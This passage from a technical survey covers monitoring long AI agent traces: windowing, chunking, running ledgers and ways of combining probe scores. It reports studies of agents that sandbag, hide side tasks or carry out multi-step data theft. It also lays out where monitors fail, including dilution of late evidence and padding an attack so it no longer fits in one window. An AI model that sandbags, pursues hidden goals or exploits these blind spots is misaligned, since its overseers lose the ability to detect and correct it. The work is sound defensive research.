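The end of a reasoning trace has a different weakness, because the model may have decided much earlier. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks that did not involve misbehavior. At each step, they estimated from the model's activations whether it had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The estimate and the text agreed on only 61.9% of steps on average. Of the mismatches they classified, 58.0% were steps where the model had apparently settled but the text still looked like deliberation.

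They then cut traces short to test whether these steps affected the answer. The model's final accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when the cut came at one of these steps than when it came at a random step. So a monitor that keeps only the end of a chain of thought may get a tidy account of a decision and miss the real reasons, which came earlier. That account might still mention a plan to cheat, but the experiment couldn't test this because the benchmarks gave the models no occasion to cheat.

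The end of a trace may be more useful to a probe than to a reader of the text. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, compared correct and incorrect runs of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B. The amount its activations changed from token to token differed most between correct and incorrect runs near the end.

All four studies used text far shorter than a long agent run, and only two involved unsafe behavior. They still suggest that any fixed rule for truncating a trace favors one type of misbehavior and risks missing others. Sliding windows avoid that risk, at least when the evidence fits inside one window.

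### Chunks against whole transcripts

A small experiment compared the two approaches on agent transcripts from METR's MALT dataset. It was a 30-hour project, so it deserves less weight than a full study, but it directly tested a misbehavior monitor.

The 553 transcripts concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could, and 293 of them were harmless. None was longer than 150,000 tokens, so each fit easily in the context window of the monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, which holds about a million tokens. The monitor scored each transcript from 0 to 100 twice, once on the whole text and once by scoring chunks of 20 consecutive messages and taking the highest score. A score of 50 or higher counted as a flag.

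When the monitor read transcripts in chunks, it caught many that it had missed when reading them whole. It caught about 93% of the missed transcripts in which the agent solved only part of a problem, about 86% of those in which the agent pretended to be a weaker model, and about 45% of those in which the agent refused to do the work. The gain was marginal for outright sabotage. Reading everything at once worked better for only one transcript in the set.

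Taking the highest score caused no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts; all the chunked monitor's errors were misses. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%.

Both methods failed on two categories. In 53 transcripts the agent followed an instruction to reason about parts of the task that it didn't need to think about, and in 17 it gave up although it still had resources to continue. The monitor scored nearly all of these transcripts close to 0 with either method. Chunking doesn't help if the monitor can't recognize the behavior even in a short chunk.

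The most likely explanation for the gains is that the sandbagging was concentrated in a few neighboring messages, which a chunk isolates from the rest, but the project didn't measure this. Chunking also improved results on the shorter transcripts, so transcript length can't fully explain the gains. Most of the agents were following instructions to sandbag, and the project tried only one chunk size, one threshold and one rather weak monitor. A stronger monitor might gain less from chunking.

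Splitting very short text into smaller pieces may not improve detection. Chan and colleagues also ran safety classifiers on 500-token chains of thought, either whole or one paragraph at a time, flagging the chain if any paragraph looked unsafe. The F1 scores were 51.8 and 51.3 on one benchmark and practically identical on two others.

Developers can find a good chunk size by testing a few sizes. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, 2025) split documents of 128,000 tokens into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens for several tasks other than monitoring. For answering questions about a text, the best size was between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the model. For all three models tested, trying each size on five documents was enough to match the best score from an exhaustive search. Monitor developers could do the same with labeled traces, but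 they would need more than five if only a few contain misbehavior.

### Judging a step before the rest exists

A monitor that works while the agent is running has to evaluate each passage before seeing what comes next. Later text can show that a suspicious passage was harmless, as when a function that returns fixed values looks like cheating until the agent replaces it with real code 30 messages later. It can also expose an earlier error, as when a wrong assumption leads to an absurd result.

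Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured something close to this effect. They had three frontier models write 237 numbered solutions to hard physics questions. Any mistakes were the models' own. Eight monitor models then looked for the first false step, if there was one. In the whole-trace condition, the monitor read the complete solution without a reference answer. In the stepwise condition, it saw each step in turn with all the earlier ones, and a single "error" verdict flagged the solution.

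| Average over eight monitors | Whole solution | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Faulty solutions never flagged | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| First false step identified exactly | 26.1% | 19.6% |

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so these monitors were already weak at the task, and reading stepwise made them slightly worse. Their ability to find the right step fell more. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that monitors rely on a solution's conclusion instead of checking each part separately, and a monitor that reads step by step doesn't see the conclusion until the last step. In a separate condition, where the monitor read the whole solution and also received the correct answer, balanced accuracy rose to 0.796. Monitors of running agents normally can't have the correct answer, because nobody knows it yet.

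The difference of 0.023 doesn't isolate the effect of hiding later steps from the monitor. As Yeadon and colleagues point out, the stepwise condition also split the solution into pieces and asked for a verdict on each one, which gave the monitor more chances to flag a correct solution. The false positive rate varied widely between monitors. When reading stepwise, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about 82% of the correct solutions, while Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3%.

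The solutions were also short, typically around ten steps for those with errors, and the monitor always had the full prefix. A sliding window also hides later steps, but it hides most of the earlier ones too. The physics result therefore gives little information about the total loss from windows on a long trace, except that part of it comes from not seeing text the agent hasn't written yet.

### When distant parts have to be read together

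No overlap can rescue evidence whose parts are farther apart than a window is wide. Xu and colleagues describe the problem with a product of three factors. They divide the score that a chunking system achieves by the ideal score, and split the ratio into

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model.

Here ρ_task is the share of the ideal score that is still attainable after the split, even if the monitor reads every chunk perfectly. The other factors account for mistakes in combining the results (ρ_agg) and in reading the chunks (ρ_model). If the split makes half of the ideal score unattainable, ρ_task is 0.5, and a better monitor can't bring the total above that because it can only improve the other two factors.

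They also show that splitting should do better beyond some length if a single reader's loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, while each extra chunk adds at most a fixed loss. In their experiments on long inputs, weaker models working in chunks could beat GPT-4o reading everything at once. But the argument assumes that the evidence stays usable after the split. This assumption failed badly on one task, where models had to use hints scattered through a long dialogue script to identify a character whose name was missing, and chunking stayed poor. Adding a 1,000-token overlap between chunks gave mixed and mostly marginal benefits across the tasks they tried it on.

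Changing the question asked of each chunk sometimes solves the problem. For example, to find the second-smallest number in a long list, we can take the two smallest numbers from each chunk and search among those. Taking only the second-smallest from each chunk could miss the answer, which may be the smallest number in its chunk. This method works because its designer knows in advance which facts from one chunk can matter to another. The designer of a monitor for unknown misbehavior usually doesn't know this.

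*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) contains an agent trace in which the parts of an attack are far apart. A user wants to steal a company's financial data, so they split the job into smaller requests, none of which is the theft itself, and mix in unrelated harmless ones. Messages 1 to 24 contain nothing worse than searches, a draft document and a new account. The first action that is harmful in itself comes at message 25, when the agent commits to emailing the company's staff. The emails go out at message 32, and the agent collects login details from the replies between messages 41 and 44. It logs in as an employee at message 51. At message 67 it announces that it will mail a summary of the data to the attacker, and it does so at message 68.

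The unsafe span is 44 messages long, from message 25 to message 68, while the median for this type of attack in the benchmark is 10. The coverage rule applies to messages as well as tokens, so windows of 20 messages with a stride of 10 are guaranteed to contain any span of up to 11 messages in full. That is enough for the median attack but not for this one. A window that ends at message 68 starts at message 49, so it contains the login and the mailing of the summary but not the emails or the stolen login details. The monitor could still catch the attack by flagging one part of it, since the emails were already harmful. With the same stride, the windows would have to be at least 53 messages long to guarantee that one contains the entire attack. An attacker who knows the window width can insert more harmless requests between the steps until the attack no longer fits.

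## Keeping a running record: extracts, ledgers and summaries

A monitor can connect actions too far apart to fit in one window if it keeps a short written record of what it has read and carries that record from window to window.

### The loop

For each window, the monitor goes through four steps:

1. It reads the new window together with the current record.
2. It updates the record. If space is short, it also shortens or deletes older entries.
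3. It judges the updated record and gives a suspicion score.
4. It discards the window and keeps the record.

If xₜ is the window at step t and mₜ is the record after that step, then

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, xₜ) and sₜ = J(mₜ),

where M is the model that writes the record, J is the judge and sₜ is the suspicion score. M and J can be the same model with different prompts. The judge works only from mₜ, so it can never use a fact that M left out.

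With 50,000-token windows and a 2,000-token record, a monitor reads about 1.08 million tokens to cover a one-million-token trace, roughly a tenth of what it would read if it reread the whole prefix at the end of each window.

ShadowMem, a monitor introduced in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), runs this loop before every tool call and shows the judge the record and the pending call. In one test, an agent found a strategy document, looked up a contact and prepared to email the document to him. ShadowMem recorded that the document was confidential, then that the contact worked for a potential competitor. The judge allowed the two searches and blocked the email.

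Other monitors show the judge more. In one prompt from *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026), the judge gets the user's request, the summary so far and the next excerpt, and must score everything the agent has done up to that point. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), which checks pure reasoning text for errors, keeps no record and rereads the problem and all the steps so far each time the model finishes a step.

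### Two harmless entries, 300,000 tokens apart

Suppose an agent is moving a company's website to new servers. Around token 120,000, it creates a storage folder called site-media and lets anyone on the internet read it, as the user asked, because the folder will hold the site's images. Around token 420,000, the agent saves a backup of the customer database to site-media. Public image folders and database backups are both routine, but together these two actions publish the customers' data.

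Whether the monitor notices misbehavior depends on what kind of record it keeps. It can quote suspicious-looking passages, list the agent's actions neutrally in a ledger, or write a summary in which it chooses what to mention.

| Record | Entry for the folder | Entry for the backup | Is the link visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted extracts | None, since the user asked for a public folder | None, or the backup command alone | No |
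| Ledger | Created folder site-media, readable by anyone | Saved customer database backup to site-media | Yes |
| Free summary | Set up storage for the site's images, as requested | Backed up the database | No |

The ledger has an advantage over a summary because its writer doesn't need to find the folder suspicious to record it. But a careless ledger could still have left out that the folder was public, by saying only "created four folders", and a careful summary could have mentioned it.

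That makes a ledger longer than an extract or a summary. If the agent makes a tool call every 2,000 tokens and each entry takes 40 tokens, a million-token trace produces a 20,000-token ledger. A monitor can read that much fairly well. But if the designer caps the record at 2,000 tokens, the writer must drop nine-tenths of the entries and again has to guess which ones will matter.

### Judging quotes without the rest of the trace

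In extract-and-evaluate monitoring, one model, the extractor, picks out quotes from the trace, and a judge scores them using a description of the task as context. The research group Aether tried this after noticing that an ordinary monitor often quoted incriminating passages but still gave a very low suspicion score.

Aether used traces from an earlier experiment, in which five models solved short Python problems while also pursuing a hidden side task. The traces, which included both reasoning and code, averaged between 3,500 and 7,800 tokens depending on the model, so the extractor could read each one in a single pass, without a loop.

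GPT-4.1 mini served as both extractor and judge. With 1% of harmless traces falsely flagged, extract-and-evaluate caught 12.0 percentage points more of the side tasks on average than the best earlier monitor. It caught 18.2 points more of the subtle side tasks, which a code-only monitor caught less than half the time, and 0.3 points fewer of the more obvious ones. These are Aether's corrected figures; a bug had nearly doubled the overall gain reported in the first version.

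With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the overall gain rose to 27.3 points. Part of the increase comes from the stronger model, since the earlier monitors all used GPT-4.1 mini. But the stronger model had to read only the quotes, so the upgrade took little extra compute.

Even with the extractor, catch rates stayed low for two side tasks, one of which was to write code at least twice as long as necessary. Aether looked at ten traces involving these tasks and found that the agent had explicitly mentioned the side task in eight, but the extractor often hadn't quoted those sentences. A plan to add comments and longer variable names doesn't look like sabotage, and the extractor passed over such plans even when it could read the entire trace. In a loop, it would also have to choose what to quote before seeing what came next.

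In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) found similar problems on harder traces, in which Claude Opus 4.6 did system administration while pursuing a hidden malicious task. They removed the agent's reasoning, so the monitors saw only tool calls and their results. In 621 of 1,200 failures by six extract-and-evaluate monitors, the monitor missed the malicious action entirely. In another 545, it found the harmful behavior but accepted an innocent explanation or gave too low a score.

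To reduce the misses, Ben-Levi and colleagues had a program add hints to the trace. One kind of hint links steps that touch the same file, however far apart they are, so a step that writes a script is linked to the later step that runs it. A program like this could connect the two uses of site-media even if neither looked suspicious. The full set of hints, which also included security warnings and a list of what the user had authorized, helped all six monitors rank malicious traces above harmless ones. The evidence for the links alone is weaker, because removing them while keeping the other hints lowered recall for one of three monitors and raised it for the other two.

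### Ledgers for known violations

Yang and colleagues proposed a ledger as a remedy for the reversal they had found, in which harmless traces of more than 30,000 tokens looked more suspicious to monitors than malicious ones. Their traces consisted of tool calls and results from an agent that reads a user's email to find out whom she owes money, then pays those people. They added email and file searches to lengthen the traces, up to more than 50,000 tokens, and planted one of four violations:

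- a payment to an address one letter away from the right one
- a payment to the wrong person for a role named by the user
- a large forbidden transfer split into several small ones
- a payment from a budget category that the user had ruled out

The ordinary monitor read the whole trace and scored it from 1 to 5. In the ledger version, a "log parser" read the whole trace and recorded the relevant facts in a ledger. A judge then scored only the ledger. Yang and colleagues measured the suspicion gap, the average score of malicious traces minus that of harmless ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on traces of more than 50,000 tokens, the gap was about 0 with the ordinary monitor and above 1.5 with the ledger for most of the violations.

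The comparison strongly favors the ledger, because the parser had a separate prompt for each violation. For the misspelled address, for example, the prompt told it to verify the recipient. Three of the four prompts asked for a verdict of PASS or FAIL, and the judge's instructions associated PASS with a score of 1 and FAIL with a score of 4. In those cases the parser had already done most of the judging. The result shows that a focused check can work at 50,000 tokens where a general search for suspicious behavior fails. It is much weaker evidence that a neutral ledger would help catch misbehavior nobody has anticipated.

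The prompt for split transfers asked for a plain list of payments and no verdict. With the ordinary monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 unexpectedly refused to evaluate between 80% and 100% of these traces, apparently because it misclassified the task as a request to help with money laundering, but it did list the payments. An entry such as "three payments of $3,100" avoids prejudging the agent but doesn't explain why the payments matter, and the neutral list sometimes failed to alert the judge, which then gave lower scores.

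### Ledgers written before anyone knows the question

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, had a model write a ledger of each trace without the advantage of knowing in advance which rule a judge would check. The model was told not to give a verdict. The study used 900 agent traces from three benchmarks, without the agents' hidden reasoning. The benchmark with the longest traces had a median length of about 28,000 tokens. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, both wrote the ledgers and judged them.

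Some of the rules required combining facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned. Nagarajan and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that the monitor gives a higher score to a random trace that breaks the rule than to a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. On these rules, the monitor scored 0.777 with the ledger. The same model scored 0.706 when reading the full trace, and a 31-billion-parameter model reading the full trace scored 0.713. Most of the gain came from the email rule.

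With the ledger, the judge read about 2,100 tokens per check instead of 30,000. Writing the ledger also takes tokens, so a single check used more in total (34,000 against 30,100), but eight separate checks used about a fifth as many tokens as they would have without it.

A detailed ledger in ordinary prose linked actions to their specifics more often than a ledger with seven fixed sections, such as a chronological list of actions and a count of operations. Across 611 actions, the prose ledger kept the recipient, amount or file next to the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for the sectioned ledger. In one trace, the sectioned ledger collapsed ten purchases into a single line and lost the amount that a spending limit depended on. Prose can therefore preserve these links better than fixed sections, as long as the writer describes the actions one by one.

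Both forms failed when the evidence was in the text that an action produced. On traces of agents operating a computer, the prose ledger had an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.896 for the full trace, because the evidence was in long file contents and command outputs. It also did worse on rules about what a message said. In a set where users could also act through tools, the ledgers often left out who had done what, which caused most of the false alarms on one rule.

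### When a monitor does better with less

When Nagarajan and colleagues gave the judge the full log of actions and results along with the ledger, AUC fell by 0.086 on the rules that combine facts and by 0.131 on a set of reworded rules from another benchmark. Adding the log helped only on the computer-use traces, where the ledger had lost the evidence.

This is partly because monitors do worse on long text, but Aether's traces were short and its judge still did better without the rest of the trace. Aether suspected that the ordinary monitor had mistaken the side task for part of the user's instructions. An agent that openly discusses its side task can make it sound like an assignment, and a judge that sees five quotes from the trace next to the actual assignment may notice the mismatch more easily.

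The order in which a monitor works can also matter. When Nagarajan and colleagues had the 12B model list the relevant actions before judging the full trace, they found no significant difference from the ledger. Aether similarly asked its ordinary monitor for the quotes before the score, but that barely helped. So hiding the rest of the trace isn't always necessary, but asking the monitor to take notes first won't reliably give the same benefit.

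### Deciding too early what to keep

In a running loop, the writer must decide what to keep before later evidence arrives. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025), a paper on answering questions about long documents, describes two ways the loop loses facts. The writer can drop an early fact because it looks irrelevant at the time, or record the fact and then lose it in a later rewrite.

Small losses add up over many rewrites. Suppose each update has a 98% chance of keeping the detail that site-media is public, independently of the other updates. With 50,000-token windows, there are six updates between the folder and the backup, and the detail survives 89% of the time. With 5,000-token windows, there are 60 updates, and it survives 30% of the time. An append-only ledger avoids this loss but keeps growing.

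False entries can persist in the same way. If the record wrongly says that the user approved putting the backup in a public folder, every later judgment relies on that mistake. The judge can't correct it because the loop has discarded the original text.

Wang and colleagues tried to train ShadowMem with reinforcement learning to keep facts that would matter later. Each update to the record earned a reward based on the judge's next decision and smaller rewards based on its later ones. ShadowMem ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and monitored the tool calls of an agent being led step by step into a harmful action.

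After training, the model with a record let 8.3% of the attacks succeed, and the agent still completed 94.4% of its harmless tasks. A judge that Wang and colleagues trained to read the whole trace let 16.7% of the attacks succeed, and the agent completed 77.8% of its harmless tasks. Without training, the model with a record blocked everything, including all the harmless tasks.

When only the next decision counted toward the reward, the success rate of attacks rose to 12.5%. When Wang and colleagues doubled the penalty for long records, it rose to 20.8%. These increases probably represent only one and three more successful attacks, since every success rate reported for these versions is a multiple of 1/24. Still, they fit the idea that a model drops useful facts from the record when it is rewarded only for the next decision or has too little space. The attacks averaged 3.4 turns and never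 exceeded 24, so they hardly tested whether a fact would stay in the record through dozens of updates.

In *MemReread*, Ji, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on much longer texts, using questions that require combining facts from different documents. One of them, MemAgent, read 5,000 tokens at a time and carried a short record forward. A version built on a 4-billion-parameter model answered 68.0% of the questions correctly when the text had 8,000 tokens and 39.8% when it had one million. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without such a loop, fell from 72.7% to 25.8%. Keeping a record can therefore still work better than reading everything at once at a million tokens, even though accuracy drops sharply. However, these systems were given the question from the start, which makes it easier to decide what to keep, while a misbehavior monitor has only a general description of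 what to look for.

### Going back to the original

A monitor can recover lost facts if it still has the original trace. Ji and colleagues' own system checks its record after reading the text. If something is missing, it writes a narrower question and reads the text again, up to three times. At one million tokens, this raised accuracy from MemAgent's 39.8% to 45.3%. In the website example, a monitor that found the backup could search the earlier text to find out who can read site-media.

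*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge both the summary and the original. A compressor reads the finished trace and produces 16 vectors, lists of numbers that a language model can process like tokens. The judge, a second model, then reads the whole trace with the vectors appended and estimates the probability that the trace is unsafe. Because the compressor processes the late evidence before selecting what to keep from the early part, it avoids the main weakness of the loop.

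With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, TRACE correctly classified 91.6% of the records in a benchmark of agent interactions. ShadowMem, which Hong and colleagues tested under its earlier name, MAGE, got 83.1%. In another of their tests, as texts grew to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's score fell from about 79% to 76%, and ShadowMem's from about 78% to 55%.

That test put the most relevant paragraphs first and added less relevant ones as the text grew. So it measured whether a monitor could retain early evidence through later filler, not whether it could recognize evidence that came late. ShadowMem's record was also limited to 512 tokens, and a longer one might have lost less information.

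When Hong and colleagues removed the vectors, accuracy on another benchmark fell from 93.4% to 47.9%. This drop may overstate the vectors' importance, because training had changed almost nothing else in the reader. TRACE also lacks the advantage a running record has on very long traces, because both models have to process the entire trace, and monitoring an unfinished run would mean compressing the trace again after each new stretch. People can't read the 16 vectors, so a reviewer can't check them for errors.

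A written record can cite the original text. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used free-form summaries with such citations to look for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. One model condensed each interaction, which could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. Another summarized hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and cited the interactions behind its conclusions so that human reviewers could open them. The second step can reveal misuse such as a click farm, where each click on its own could be ordinary website testing.

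Human raters found 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. But they compared each summary only with its own interaction, so a detail that mattered only in light of another interaction could be missing without counting as an error. The citations don't solve this problem, because they lead reviewers only to interactions the summarizer has already identified as important.

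## Combining scores from many positions

A running record keeps evidence from each part of a trace in words. A monitor can instead score each part and combine the scores with a formula. Combining the scores takes almost no computation, but the monitor keeps only a number for each part, so the choice of formula matters a lot.

The scores can come from a language model that reads the trace in windows, or from a probe. As a language model processes a token, every layer produces activations, lists of numbers that represent the token and its context. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for the token. The agent's own model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every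 layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor.

On a million-token trace, a probe produces a million scores, and the developer needs one verdict.

### Five rules

In this table, s₁ to sₙ are the scores at the n positions of a trace. The last two columns show each rule's result on the made-up eight-window trace from the first section, for the five safe windows alone and for the whole trace.

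| Rule | Combined score | Windows 1–5 | All 8 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Maximum | largest sₜ | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Rolling mean, then maximum | largest rₜ, where rₜ = (1/w) Σ sⱼ for j from t − w + 1 to t | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Exponential moving average, then maximum | largest eₜ, where eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁ and e₀ = 0 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Attention weighting | Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(qⱼ) / Σₖ exp(qₖ) | 0.64 | 0.76 |

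The rolling mean here covers w = 2 windows, and the moving average uses α = 0.5. Both give a wider gap between the scores of the safe part and the whole trace than the other rules do. Deleting the temporary folder raised the score of only one window, while the cheating raised the scores of two in a row. With a threshold of 0.5, either rule would raise the alarm after window 7 and not for the folder deletion.

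Attention weighting gives each position two numbers, a value vⱼ for how suspicious it is and a relevance qⱼ for how much it should count. The example sets vⱼ = sⱼ and qⱼ = 10sⱼ, but a trained attention probe learns the two separately.

An exponential moving average gives most of its weight to recent scores. A score from k positions ago has a weight of α(1 − α)ᵏ, so with α = 0.5 the latest ten scores carry 99.9% of the weight. CUSUM, a running sum that never falls below zero, can accumulate weak evidence over many more positions.

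### Dilution and false alarms

An unsafe span of 1,000 tokens has 0.1% of the weight in a mean of 1,000,000 token scores. If every token in the span scores 0.9 and every other token scores 0.05, the mean rises from 0.05 to 0.05085.

In principle, a monitor could still detect such a small rise, because averaging also reduces noise. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses this on streams of queries to detect when someone is triggering a hidden backdoor in a model, and notes that averaging W scores divides their variance by W if the scores depend only weakly on each other. But that helps only if safe traces all have nearly the same average. A harmless job on a login system might average 0.06 because it often mentions passwords, and that difference from other safe traces is more than ten times the rise from the unsafe span.

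Anthropic researchers started using the moving average because of dilution. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognize prompts asking for help with biological weapons. When they averaged its scores over the whole prompt, the probe did worse than the smallest language-model classifier they tested, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the model it protected. When they took the maximum of a moving average instead, the same kind of probe did better than a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the protected model.

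Attention weighting delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a probe gives each token of a 1,000-token unsafe span 100 times the weight of a harmless token. The span gets 92% of the total weight in a text of 10,000 tokens, but only 9% in a text of one million.

The maximum has no dilution problem, but the chance of a false alarm grows with every window, as in the 84-window example from the first section. If the monitor wrongly flags each window with probability p, independently of the others, that chance over n windows is

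1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of the 39 overlapping windows that cover a million-token trace has a 2% false-alarm rate, the monitor will wrongly flag 1 − 0.98³⁹, or about 54.5%, of safe traces. Reducing that to 1% would require a rate of about 0.026% per window. A probe that takes the maximum over a million separate token scores would need a rate of about one in 100 million per token to meet the same 1% target.

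Overlapping windows aren't independent, since a phrase that looks suspicious in one window also appears in its neighbor. That usually makes false alarms cluster in fewer traces, so 54.5% is probably too high. But 20 of the 39 windows cover the trace without overlapping, and if their errors were independent, those 20 alone would cause a false alarm on 33% of safe traces. Their errors may also be related, because a computer security task can look suspicious from start to finish. The reliable way to measure the false alarm rate per trace is to run the monitor on many complete safe traces.

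False alarms accumulate on long texts in practice. *Temporal Risk Assessment and Concept Editing for Safer Language Generation* (2026) tested two detectors that score a model's answer while the model is writing it. For both, most false alarms on one benchmark came from the longest fifth of the safe answers.

### Probes on prompts of 900,000 tokens

Google DeepMind measured both problems near the million-token scale. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it processed users' inputs, so the study doesn't cover reasoning text or agent traces.

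The team trained nearly all of its probes on short prompts. To make long safe prompts, they took ordinary coding requests and had Gemini reproduce related open-source code, which they placed before or after the requests until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, they put a harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last repository. They also used short prompts to choose each probe's threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

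| Monitor | Rule | Long attacks missed | Long safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | Attention weighting | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe | Moving average, then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax probe | Maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | Maximum | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe | Rolling weighted mean, then maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% |
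| Attention probe trained on long prompts | Attention weighting | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a monitoring prompt | None (reads everything) | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The mean and the attention probe failed as the arithmetic of dilution predicts. The selected probe avoids dilution by weighting tokens only against their neighbors. For each stretch of ten tokens, it computes

v̄ₜ = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ, for j from t − 9 to t,

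and then takes the largest v̄ₜ. Another 900,000 tokens of code can't change the average of the ten tokens that contain the attack. A ten-token window also holds more information than ten words of text would, because each token's activations can reflect what came before it.

A MultiMax probe has several heads that each score every token differently, and it adds up the highest score from each head. The 82.14% is an extreme result for this kind of rule. Another probe with 20 heads, which used rolling windows in training and plain maximums in testing, also missed no long attacks but flagged only 6.53% of the safe prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that the quality of these probes varied a lot with their random starting values. For every design, they trained 100 versions and kept the one that did best on the validation data.

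The thresholds also put the maximum at a disadvantage. The highest of 900,000 scores is usually greater than the highest of a few thousand, even when all the text is harmless, so a threshold chosen on short prompts is too low for long ones. Raising it would have removed some false alarms but might have let some attacks through. The table shows how each rule performs when a developer tunes a probe on short text and then uses it on long text, not the best result the rule could achieve on long text.

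Nearly all the miss rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, so the selected probe probably missed seven attacks out of 231. Even a probe that missed none of the 231 could have a true miss rate of about 1%.

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe, probably because it learned to give harmless tokens much less weight. In the earlier example, a ratio of 10,000 instead of 100 would give the unsafe span 91% of the weight in a million-token text. But the activations for long prompts didn't fit in the memory of Google's chips, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive as training on short prompts. This expense comes once for each probe, not each time the probe runs, but it adds up when a developer tries many designs. The selected probe did nearly as well on long prompts without being trained on them.

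All of these rules can run while the text is still growing. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe needs to store only two numbers per head, the weighted average so far, A, and the total weight so far, Z. When a token arrives with relevance q and value v, the probe updates them to

Z′ = Z + exp(q) and A′ = A + (exp(q) / Z′)(v − A).

The update also makes late misbehavior harder to detect. Near the start of a trace, Z is small, so an attack can quickly push the average A above the threshold. After 900,000 harmless tokens, Z is large, and the same attack barely moves A. A monitor that checks A continuously could therefore catch an early attack and miss an identical late one.

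The long attacks in this study were self-contained requests, and the selected probe did much worse on short prompts whose harmful purpose was harder to see. It missed 26.25% of conversations that turned malicious over several turns and 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5.41% of the conversations, but it also flagged 75.41% of the harmless ones about similar topics. Changing how a probe combines scores can solve the length problem, but it doesn't help when the token scores don't separate an attack from ordinary security work.

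### Brief evidence and scattered evidence

On short texts, averaging can beat the maximum. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a model's response could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. The texts had at most about 4,000 tokens. Mean, attention and softmax probes did best (a softmax probe weights each token by its own score). The maximum and the maximum of a 40-token rolling mean did worse on most test sets. Their explanation is that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, while a maximum responds to the most alarming word. Their attention probe made the same kind of mistake when it rated a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes. It changed its rating when they removed the word "emergency".

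The maximum score works better than the mean when the evidence is concentrated in a short passage. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used probes to detect false statements in models' answers. With Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, the maximum beat the mean by 8.1 points of AUC when answers were limited to 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024. The gap also grew for a 70-billion-parameter model, but not for an 8-billion-parameter one, whose answers stayed shorter.

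Agent traces can contain both kinds of evidence. An agent may state in one sentence that it will fake a test result, or it may leave out inconvenient facts in dozens of places without saying so. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed complete agent traces through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. Each probe scored the tokens the agent had written, and the highest score became the score for the trace, for both kinds of evidence. Replaying a trace through another model lets a developer use a probe without access to the agent's own activations.

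A rolling mean offers a compromise, but the width of its window determines which evidence it detects best. If a share p of an agent's steps show signs of misbehavior, a window of W steps contains Wp of them on average. *SpecGuard* finds that when the activity continues over a long stretch, wide windows help once Wp is at least 1. If one step in 50 is suspicious, the window should therefore cover at least 50 steps. A single burst of three suspicious steps would make up only 6% of a 50-step window, so detecting it requires a narrow one. *SpecGuard* therefore recommends using a few widths at once. Each extra width adds chances of a false alarm, so the developer has to raise the thresholds to compensate.

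### Learning from labels on whole exchanges

Training a probe to score single tokens is difficult because labels usually apply to whole texts. For example, a human or a model may label a conversation as harmful without labeling each token in it.

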